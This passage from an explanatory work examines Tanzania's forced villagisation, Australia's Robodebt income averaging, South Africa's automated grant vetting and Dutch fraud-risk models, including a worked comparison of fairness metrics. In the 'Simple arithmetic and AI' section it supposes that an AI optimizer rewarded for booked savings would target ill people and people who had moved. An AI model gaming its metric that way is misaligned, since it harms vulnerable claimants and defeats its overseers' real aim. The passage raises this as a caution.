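### Choosing sites and moving people

Officials wanted large villages beside main roads. Nyerere spoke of up to 500 families in each, and a 1975 law set 250 households as the standard for registration. The central government gave districts a deadline but few other instructions, so their methods varied.

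According to Coulson, the road rule led officials in Karagwe to move people from the fertile valleys they farmed up to the hilltops, where the roads ran. In neighboring Kibondo, officials moved people down from fertile hills to the road below. In the Mwanza region, officials put houses on the best cotton land. In Sumbawanga and many other areas, people had to settle on poor soil around missions or water supplies, far from the land that had produced most of the surplus.

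Officials rounded up large numbers of people at short notice and trucked them to sites several miles away, according to a 1984 account that Johnston quotes. In some cases they destroyed the old houses so that nobody could return. African Arguments reports that they burned whole villages. Abrahams writes that physical violence does not seem to have been common, although the threat of it was present. Officials often showed people a site, left them there with their belongings and told them to build.

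### What officials counted

The government measured progress by the number of registered villages and the number of people living in them. *The Impact of the Universal Primary Education Program on Labor Market Outcomes* (Delesalle, 2018) reproduces the figures below from a 1982 study. The last column shows the average number of residents per village.

| Year | Registered villages | Residents | Average residents per village |
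|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 5,631 | 2,028,164 | 360 |
| 1974 | 5,008 | 2,560,474 | 511 |
| 1975 | 6,944 | 9,140,229 | 1,316 |
| 1976 | 7,658 | 13,067,220 | 1,706 |

By this measure the program succeeded, since at least 80% of rural Tanzanians lived in registered villages by the end of 1976. But the table does not show how many people moved. *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania* (Briggs 1979) notes in a footnote that officials created some villages in the Rufiji River delta by drawing boundaries around people who stayed where they were. Other farmers already lived in large villages, and the government exempted some densely settled areas, such as the coffee-growing slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro.

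This may partly explain why the estimates vary so widely. James Scott, as cited by African Arguments, says that officials forcibly relocated at least five million people. Mapolu, in *Tanzania*, says that as many as nine million moved between 1973 and 1975, and Delesalle gives more than ten million for 1974 to 1977. The number of registered residents rose by 11 million between 1973 and 1976, so the highest estimates imply that few of these new residents joined a village without moving.

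### Soil, water and the walk to the fields

An official who put 2,000 people on a barren hilltop added as much to the count of people resettled as one who found them good land and a reliable well. The count also left out how far villagers had to walk to their fields, which depended partly on the size of the village.

Suppose each resident needs half a hectare of crops and two more left fallow, all in a circle around the houses. In a village of 360 people, the average in 1973, the farthest fields are 1.7 kilometers away. In a village of 1,706, the average in 1976, they are 3.7 kilometers away, a round trip of more than seven kilometers. Villagers could avoid the walk by planting the nearest fields every year, but this would wear out the soil.

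The researcher Philip Raikes, whose work Johnston summarizes, reported that people spent more time walking to their fields and overused the land close to the village. They also had to go farther for firewood and drinking water, and crops in distant fields were more vulnerable to vermin.

The time of year also mattered, because farmers who depend on rain have only a few weeks to plant, and a family that spent those weeks building a house could not make up the time later. Coulson reports that food plantings fell in 1974. Most districts responded by reviving colonial rules that required each farmer to cultivate a minimum area. Farmers in Dodoma were to carry a card proving that they had planted six acres for each wife, and could not board a bus or train without it.

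### Food, drought and oil

Johnston reports that Tanzania's net imports of maize, rice and wheat rose from 13,000 tons in 1966/67 to nearly 450,000 in 1973/74. They fell to about 270,000 and 190,000 tons in the next two years, and to around 100,000 in the late 1970s.

Resettlement probably did not cause most of the 1973/74 peak in imports, because most of the moves came afterward. Earlier operations had reduced supplies from some areas, including the maize-growing district of Ismani, but there was also a drought in 1973–74. Imports later fell, but not necessarily because harvests had recovered. In August 1974 Nyerere warned that the country would not have enough foreign currency to import food the following year.

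Drought is a less convincing explanation for the shortages that followed. Carlitz and colleagues estimated planting-season rainfall in 52 districts from weather-station records. They found almost no shortfall on average in 1974 and only small ones in 1975 and 1976, although averages can hide a local drought. Mapolu also cites Coulson's judgment that the decade's rainfall figures do not support blaming drought.

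The rise in oil prices in 1973 probably had little direct effect on farmers who worked with hand hoes, though it made fuel more expensive for grain trucks and used up foreign currency. The volume of Tanzania's exports fell mainly between 1974 and 1977, before the serious decline in what those exports could buy abroad, so world prices explain little of that fall.

Prices inside Tanzania may explain more. State marketing agencies kept a large share of the sale price of crops, and an overvalued currency further reduced what farmers received for exports. Many farmers sold their food crops illegally. By one estimate, about 75% of marketed maize was sold this way from the 1970s to 1984. Official grain purchases, which fell sharply between 1970/71 and 1974/75, are therefore a poor guide to how much food farmers grew.

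Those purchases recovered in the late 1970s, while people were still living in the new villages. The recovery is evidence that resettlement had not ruined food farming for good, although the government had also raised the price it paid for maize by then.

Export crop figures only partly support the view that resettlement reduced production. Between the early 1970s and 1976–78, average cashew production fell from 122,000 tons to 82,000, while coffee, grown partly in exempt areas, rose from 49,000 to 51,000. This difference is what we would expect if resettlement reduced production. But sisal also fell, from 169,000 tons to 105,000, even though it grew mainly on plantations.

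Johnston concludes that the government's farm and economic policies would have caused a crisis even without the external shocks. Raikes (1979), commenting on Lofchie's *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania*, thought the article misleading in several respects but accepted that farm policy had contributed to the shortfall of 1974–75. Neither estimates how much food the country lost to resettlement alone.

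### Scott's explanation and its critics

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott treats the Tanzanian villages as an example of high modernism, which *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes as the effort to order the social world using science and theory. On this view, planners preferred villages that looked modern on a map and overrode what farmers knew about their own land. Much of this knowledge is practical and local, such as which slope stays damp in a dry year or which field wild pigs will raid. Farmers seldom write it down, and it may be of little use elsewhere.

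Scott, quoted by Carlitz and colleagues, also argues that the speed of the moves was meant to "rip the peasantry from their traditional surroundings and networks". This seems to overstate what farmers lost. Most people moved less than five kilometers, according to Delesalle, so they would still have known the local climate and could often have reached their old fields.

There is stronger evidence that planners ignored farmers' knowledge when they chose sites. In Karagwe, people in the valleys could have told officials that the hilltops were worse for farming, though officials could also have seen this from where the crops were growing, without specialized local knowledge. They could ignore it because farmers had no power to refuse to move.

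Raikes saw coercion as central to the problem. In a passage quoted by Johnston, he argued that coercion leads to badly designed policies, which officials then have to enforce because they are badly designed. Coercion also blocks criticism, he said, because officials have already decided that the problem is peasant obstinacy. This adds to Scott's explanation by showing why officials who could have learned from farmers did not.

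An AI policy optimizer with good soil maps might have kept houses off the cotton fields. But it would still have missed anything the maps left out, unless farmers could reject a site and make the system account for their reasons.

Many voluntary villages also did badly, which coercion does not explain. Nyerere had warned that on a shared project everyone may do only as much as the laziest member. Poor bookkeeping, theft and aid that did not depend on results made matters worse. These failures of incentives and administration would have occurred even on good land.

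Low crop prices can explain why farmers, including those who never moved, sold less to the state, but not why officials built on fertile land. In *Hayek Against Ujamaa*, Myers (2025) blames the collapse on planners' disregard for markets, cultural practices and local knowledge, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather what millions of separate people know. *Operation Vijiji and Local Ecological Consciousness* (2007), a study of the Iraqw area in northern Tanzania, argues that earlier explanations neglected environmental concerns rooted in local beliefs about the world.

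Others disagree about what the officials wanted. Mapolu sees resettlement as an attempt by the class that ran the state to control what peasants produced. In *Government of Development*, Schneider argues that the officials' conduct went far beyond narrow self-interest, and examines the ideas and practices that led them to think they were entitled to direct peasants' lives. If Schneider is right, replacing self-interested officials with well-meaning ones would not have prevented the coercion.

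### Schools, clinics and long-run effects

The program coincided with a rise in school enrollment among children aged 7 to 13, from 43.1% in 1974 to 90.4% in 1978, according to Delesalle. Larger villages brought children closer to schools, but the government also abolished fees, made primary education compulsory and trained 10,000 teachers. We therefore can't tell from the enrollment figures how much of the gain depended on moving people. Teachers were still scarce, which may have reduced the quality of lessons.

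The evidence on clinics and water is thinner. Johnston reports that government running costs for health, education and water more than tripled between 1972/73 and 1978/79. But inflation was high in those years, and spending does not show how many people could reach a working clinic. Johnston quotes a Tanzanian economist who wrote in 1986 that basic social services had deteriorated.

In his 2012 doctoral thesis, Philip Osafo-Kwaako studied the longer-term effects of living in areas that had gone through the program. He compared older people with age groups that had experienced either resettlement or the new political lessons in schools, but not both. Carlitz and colleagues, including Osafo-Kwaako, summarize the results as better schooling and public services but lower household consumption.

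Delesalle found that education raised consumption, especially among farming households. The study compared people too old for the school expansion with those young enough to benefit, across regions that started with different levels of schooling. The two findings are compatible because schooling could have made people better off while other effects of resettlement made them poorer.

Carlitz and colleagues studied national identity using surveys from 2005 and 2008 that asked people whether they felt more Tanzanian or more a member of their ethnic group. They compared 849 people across two age groups, those born in 1960–71, who were young enough to take the new political lessons at school, and those born in 1948–59, who were too old. They then checked whether the gap between the groups was wider in districts where more of the rural population had lived in registered villages.

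Where the share of people in registered villages was 8 percentage points higher, the younger group's attachment to the nation rose by about 0.05 relative to the older group's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Men in the younger group were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. People who started school after the program ended showed little effect, which suggests that the lessons mattered more than schooling in general. Resettlement alone appears to have done little for national identity, since older people in heavily resettled districts felt no more Tanzanian than those elsewhere.

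The surveys recorded where people lived as adults, not where they grew up, so some respondents may be counted in the wrong district. The researchers calculate that migration is unlikely to explain much of the result.

The younger group in heavily resettled districts was also more willing to accept one-party rule and less likely to demand democratic accountability. Trust between ethnic groups hardly changed. Citizens who demand less of their leaders are also less likely to report that a policy is hurting them, even though a government might count their stronger loyalty as a success.

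### Undoing the moves

In October 1974, members of the ruling party's National Executive Committee toured the regions to assess the resettlement and its likely effect on food supplies. The resettlement continued, and the number of registered village residents rose by more than six million in the next year's count. Officials in the western regions planned to send back people who had run away from the new villages.

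The government repealed the village law in 1982, about eight years after the largest moves began. Many people then tried to return to their former homes, and land disputes have continued for decades. Resettlement was harder to reverse than the Madras famine wage, which the government there was able to raise with a single order, because giving one family back its old field could mean taking it from another that had farmed it for years.

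## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an unlawful calculation to demand money from about 433,000 people who had received benefits, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. This happened despite competitive elections, independent courts, a free press and an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against government). India's sterilization drive and Tanzania's resettlement, by contrast, took place under governments that ordinary people could hardly oppose.

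### Income averaging

How much benefit a person could receive depended on what they earned each fortnight. Claimants reported this income to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments. The department also obtained income figures covering longer periods from the tax office. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, describes how the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

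Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so all 13 reports look false.

The size of her debt depends on the benefit's income test. Suppose the full benefit is A$530 a fortnight and the first A$104 of income does not affect it. Each dollar of the next A$150 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduces it by 60 cents. These were roughly the rules for a single unemployed person in 2016–17. On an assumed income of A$1,000, the reduction is:

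0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60

The department would conclude that she was entitled to A$7.40 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights it would demand A$6,793.80 of the A$6,890 she received.

The table compares her with two other people who earned A$26,000 that year, claimed for the same 13 fortnights and reported no income.

| Actual earnings | Real overpayment | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
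| A$2,000 a fortnight before claiming, nothing afterward | A$0 | A$6,793.80 |
| A$1,000 in every fortnight | A$6,793.80 | A$6,793.80 |
| Nothing before claiming, A$2,000 a fortnight afterward | A$6,890 | A$6,793.80 |

The tax record is accurate in all three cases, but an annual total cannot show when someone earned the money.

Averaging can also create a false debt for someone who was on benefit all year. A casual worker whose fortnightly earnings alternate between A$1,500 and nothing should get no benefit in 13 fortnights and the full A$530 in the other 13. If the department assumes the worker earned A$750 every fortnight, it calculates a debt of about A$2,798, even if the worker reported every dollar.

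Many of the people the scheme targeted had irregular earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analyzed the scheme for a later public inquiry, notes in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially ill-suited to students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Officials seldom used averaging before 2015, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular, according to a government summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary also describes a 2014 Human Services test in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand. The test counted small differences as well as large ones, so it does not show how large the typical error was.

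### The reversed burden of proof

The department asked the person to explain the discrepancy. If they did not give enough information, it decided that they owed the money, without having to prove that they had been overpaid. It then took repayments from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry the government set up in 2022. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier. In a pilot in mid-2015, about 60% of the people the Department of Human Services tried to contact did not respond, far more than its budget estimates had assumed. Some had probably moved house or could not find the records. The department treated silence as evidence of a debt, much as England's poor law officials had treated refusal of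 the workhouse as evidence that a person did not need help.

This also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. The department announced that about 80% of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. The 80% included people whom the department had never shown to owe anything, because a letter that nobody answered could also end in a debt.

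Some recipients did owe money. The later court settlement included a group whose debts, when staff recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the sums already collected. The totals for unlawful debts therefore overstate how much the government demanded from people who owed nothing.

### Savings as the objective

The idea for Robodebt came from the compliance branch of Human Services, where managers were under pressure in 2014 to handle more cases. That December, Scott Morrison became minister for social services. He described himself as a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and wanted his portfolio to help balance the budget.

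In May 2015 the government announced welfare compliance measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the measure that began Robodebt. The stated aim was to pay people the correct amount. But once the savings were in the budget, officials also had a savings target to meet, much as Indian districts had sterilization targets.

An official who wanted correct payments would have dropped the method after the 2014 test, in which it gave a different answer in 95% of cases. An official who needed savings would have had a reason to keep it, because a false debt was as useful as a real one until someone successfully challenged it. The Royal Commission concluded that because of the focus on savings and numbers, stopping was "never an option".

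The scheme never produced the planned savings. Planners had overestimated the number and average size of the debts, and the department had to hire many temporary staff because its online system worked so badly. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that the scheme cost the government A$565.2 million overall. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) later put the cost above A$2.4 billion.

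The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare departments document the assumptions behind such savings estimates and show them to the finance department. That might have exposed the low response rate in the pilot, but it would not have removed the incentive to count a debt as a saving before anyone had checked it.

### Warnings that failed to stop the scheme

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 one of its lawyers advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Morrison signed a briefing that said the proposal would need new legislation.

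By early March the version of the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that the way officials assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change, and that no legislation was needed. Ministers who had not followed the proposal's development could not have known that they were approving averaging.

Officials within Human Services also withheld or disregarded bad news. After the pilot, staff drafted a brief for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager stopped it from going to her. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell directly in January 2017, but the commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

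That same month, while Campbell was away, the acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. The commission found that Campbell had staff stop work on the advice because she was worried that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. It also found that the two departments deceived the Ombudsman's office, so one of the best chances to end the scheme was lost.

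People who challenged their debts often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept using the method on others. The commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings and that the departments report them to senior officials.

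Public criticism was loud by January 2017. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use but left averaging in place. His office also used the media against recipients who complained, which the commission called an abuse of power. Tudge knew by July 2017 that at least two people had killed themselves and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a full review.

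Robodebt therefore weakens the argument that calculated schemes do serious harm only under authoritarian rule. One difference from India may be that fewer voters were at risk. Millions of Indian families feared sterilization, whereas Robodebt affected less than 2% of Australians. Ministers also presented the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. The harm was still far smaller than in the famines described earlier, so democracy may have limited it.

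### Refunds, settlements and findings of corruption

The government stopped the scheme in November 2019, the same month that recipients began a class action. In 2020 it reduced the affected debts to zero and began repaying what it had collected. The table gives the main sums from Justice Beach's judgment.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | at least A$1.763 billion | about 433,000 |
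| Money collected | about A$751 million | about 381,000 |
| First settlement, agreed in 2020 and approved in 2021 | about A$112 million | |
| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 and approved in June 2026 | A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs | |

The average debt was therefore about A$4,070. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, gives nearly the same totals, while Eureka Street reports 526,000 people.

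More than half of the recipients of the first settlement got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. Two recipients used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to the second settlement before the court heard their appeal.

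Under the new settlement, people who repaid money can claim A$1,750 without proving further loss. Others can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead seek an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. If a debt contributed to a person's death, close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness the death caused them. The last payments are due by July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

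About 125,000 people registered. Unlike the first settlement, the second pays only people who register. One objector told the court that many vulnerable people would not realize they had to. Compensation can therefore miss people for much the same reason the original letters did.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) reported on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by MP Kate Chaney, names them as Serena Wilson of Social Services, who misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and Mark Withnell of Human Services, who misled Social Services officials during preparation of the 2015 cabinet proposal.

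According to ACOSS (2026), Australia's main welfare advocacy group, the anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison and Campbell of corruption and did not refer either of the two people it found corrupt for prosecution. The Royal Commission had said that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed his departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading.

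The Royal Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, rules that outside experts can inspect, and a body to audit the systems. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that a member of parliament was still proposing mandatory transparency, human oversight and review rights in September 2026. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that recent reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons governments build harmful systems.

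### South Africa's automated vetting

Robodebt pursued people who had already received benefits, whereas South Africa used automated checks to decide who could get its Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month, roughly half the amount the government considers necessary to buy enough food.

Under South African regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online. Software then checked their bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in an article for Wits University that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. Robodebt spread earnings over months when people had none, while the South African test could treat a single deposit as a sign of regular support.

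The number of people paid fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rand. Some of those who dropped out may have found work, so the fall does not show how many people were wrongly refused by the checks. Roberts (2026) reports that groups challenging the system claimed in court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. A high failure rate among appeals does not prove that the refusals were wrong, but an appeal offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty data.

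In January 2025 the High Court found that the system's design unlawfully excluded millions of eligible people (Roberts, 2026). It declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorized the bank and database checks, and ordered the government to accept applications in person, gradually increase the grant and raise the income limit. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on August 25, 2026, but had not ruled by November 25, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government was delaying a permanent replacement until the judgment.

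The two sides disagree about how many people the state should plan to pay. The High Court accepted that up to 18.3 million could qualify. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the treasury objects that the court should not have assumed a budget for about 18 million people when the current number is 8 to 10 million. But the current number leaves out anyone who never applied because they had no phone or internet access. If the state budgets from that number, a barrier to applying will look like low demand, just as falling claims in England looked like falling need.

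The groups that brought the case accuse the government of using such barriers deliberately to limit spending. Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost the government about R81 billion a year, compared with R36 billion for 8 million. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports an official warning of up to R139 billion, which presumably includes the larger grant that the court ordered. A government could reasonably decide that it cannot afford this, but that would not make a one-off loan income.

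### Simple arithmetic and AI

Robodebt used no machine learning and, unlike some Dutch systems, did not score people's risk of fraud. It divided a person's total income by a number of fortnights, applied an income test to the average, and subtracted the resulting entitlement from the benefits paid. The scheme is so simple that it is not evidence that machine learning is biased or too complex to understand. Government lawyers understood the problem with averaging before the first letter went out, yet the scheme ran for four years. This suggests that making an AI system's reasoning easy to inspect will not be enough unless someone who finds a fault can also stop the system.

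Automation caused harm by removing a limit on how many debts the scheme could raise. When staff had to look for other evidence before relying on averaging, the number of debts they could raise depended on how much time they had. Human Services removed much of that limit by making recipients find the evidence instead. An AI system could likewise apply any flawed rule to more people than staff could, whether or not it had learned the rule from data.

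Better software could have prevented many of the errors. Even a basic program could have cleared the woman who lost her job if it had her payroll records for each fortnight. With only the annual total, the most advanced model would have had to estimate when she was paid, but the law required her actual income.

More capable software could also have made the scheme worse. Suppose the department had trained a model on its own records to find the cases most likely to end in a debt. Those records counted many unanswered letters as debts, so the model could have learned to pick people who were unlikely to reply, such as those who were ill or had moved. An AI policy optimizer set to maximize booked savings would also have scored higher by picking them. Much of that incentive would disappear if the optimizer were scored only on debts that an independent reviewer had confirmed.

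In 2017, Human Services put staff back into the process by requiring a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. Staff still had to use averaging if the recipient sent no evidence, so the false debts continued.

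## Dutch benefit fraud models

Dutch agencies have used models to predict which claimants are likely to have made a mistake or committed fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, applied the same calculation to everyone whose records failed to match. In the best-known Dutch failure, the childcare benefits scandal, the national tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam then tried to build a fair and open fraud model for its own welfare office, but abandoned it after a live trial in 2023.

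### How a small fault became a large debt

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance that depends on their income. They estimate their income in advance, receive payments based on that estimate and settle the difference later. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry, said in a speech presenting its findings that this put large financial risks on ordinary people. The law also had no hardship clause to let officials make exceptions.

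The tax authority greatly increased the risk by treating the allowance as all or nothing. Suppose a year's childcare costs €13,000, of which the state pays €12,000 and the parents €1,000, but the parents can prove that they paid only €800 of their share. A proportional rule would cut the allowance by the unproven fraction of the costs (€200 of €13,000), so they would repay about €185. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the whole €12,000, 65 times as much.

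*Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the report of an earlier inquiry by the Dutch lower house, describes two other practices that harmed parents. Under the "80/20" approach, officials stopped benefits for whole groups of parents. The name came from an assumption that about 80% of a suspect group were at fault, and officials accepted the risk of stopping benefits for honest parents who had no way to clear themselves. The tax authority also refused payment plans to parents it decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

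Civil servants at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who had not knowingly done anything wrong. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach from 2011 until October 2019. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the court later said it regretted changing course too late.

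The 2020 inquiry concluded that the law had not strictly required such harsh treatment. Van Nispen's committee put more of the blame on the law, because parliament had left a key provision, article 26, unclear. Both can be right, since the unclear article allowed a harsh reading and for eight years the judges did not replace it with a milder one.

### What the risk model added

The tax authority's risk classification model scored applications for the allowance, and staff checked those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

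The model and the repayment rule did different kinds of harm. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch families all have the €200 shortfall described above, and the model selects 5% of the Dutch families and 10% of the non-Dutch families for a check. Under the all-or-nothing rule, 150 families must repay a total of €1.8 million, and two-thirds of them are non-Dutch.

If the authority audits the model, removes the bias and checks 7.5% of each group, 150 families still owe €1.8 million. The debt is now split evenly between the groups, but the average family owes as much as before. If the authority keeps the biased model but switches to proportional repayment, 150 families owe about €28,000 in total. In this example, the repayment rule causes nearly all the financial loss, and the model's bias distributes it unfairly.

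The causes of harm are harder to separate in practice. A biased model also harms people regardless of the size of their debt, by subjecting them to suspicion because of their nationality. Some families came under investigation through the group approach and might have lost their benefits even without a model. Neither parliamentary inquiry reports how many families each cause harmed.

### Two inquiries and a slow repair

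In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of several hundred families. Officials regarded the matter as an isolated case that they had already resolved. The 2020 inquiry found that the tax authority, the lawmakers and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that parliament had repeatedly received late, incomplete and incorrect information. The government resigned in January 2021.

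According to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the first inquiry had established what happened but not why it was possible. Van Nispen blamed wrong choices politicians had made when they designed and changed the laws on social security and allowances. In a later debate in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, a member of parliament summed up the report's main message as a warning that another such scandal could happen tomorrow.

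The government had finished nearly all its basic assessments of parents' claims before 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a progress letter to parliament. Claims for additional damage, such as harm to their health, are taking longer. Parents can use a government website, where they may get an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose the foundation, perhaps because they don't want to deal with the state again.

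The foundation was completing about 300 cases a month in September but needed to complete at least 675 a month for everyone eligible to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss that deadline. The responsible minister said a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

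The government is also helping young people whom the authorities removed from affected parents' homes (1848.nl, *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)*, 2026). In a ruling published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to the parliamentary question *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

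### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applies for social assistance, a caseworker can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would see fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases.

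Amsterdam's model was meant to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much social assistance has to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city estimated that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. Staff judgment partly determined which cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn staff prejudices. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

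Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that works out points for each input and adds them up. Suppose an applicant starts at −0.4, gains 0.5 for an earlier benefit claim and gains 0.3 for the number of addresses on file. The total, 0.4, converts to a risk score:

1/(1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60

Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, so it would flag this applicant. Without the points for addresses, the score would be 0.52, so a caseworker could see that the addresses had caused the flag.

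The model used 15 inputs, including assets and past benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. The city published an entry on the model, titled *Researchworthiness*, in the public Algorithm Register and later gave journalists the model's code. According to the entry, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision.

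### The claimants' council objects

The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, and worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

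It also called the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the imaginary benefit check in the opening section would flag about four honest applicants for each fraudulent one. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud, so a larger share of its flags could have been correct.

The designers removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but the city went ahead. The council could improve the model but had no power to stop it. In December 2023 the city's executive proposed abolishing the council, and the city council abolished it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The proposal came within weeks of the end of the pilot, but the timing alone does not show that the two were connected.

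### Choosing a measure of fairness

The designers then had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model. In the table, a wrongly flagged applicant is someone whose application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
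| Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

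### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A need investigating, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B, and the model flags 80% of them in each group. The wrongful-flag rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not need investigating. Precision is the share of flagged people who do need investigating.

| | Group A | Group B with A's wrongful-flag rate | Group B with A's precision |
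|---|---|---|---|
| Need investigating | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Precision | 67% | 47% | 67% |

Group B has fewer real cases to find and more people whom the model can flag by mistake. If the wrongful-flag rates are equal, a flag therefore means less in group B. To make flags equally reliable, the model has to flag fewer innocent people in B, and then an innocent person in A faces more than twice the risk. The general relationship is:

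wrongful-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of real cases caught

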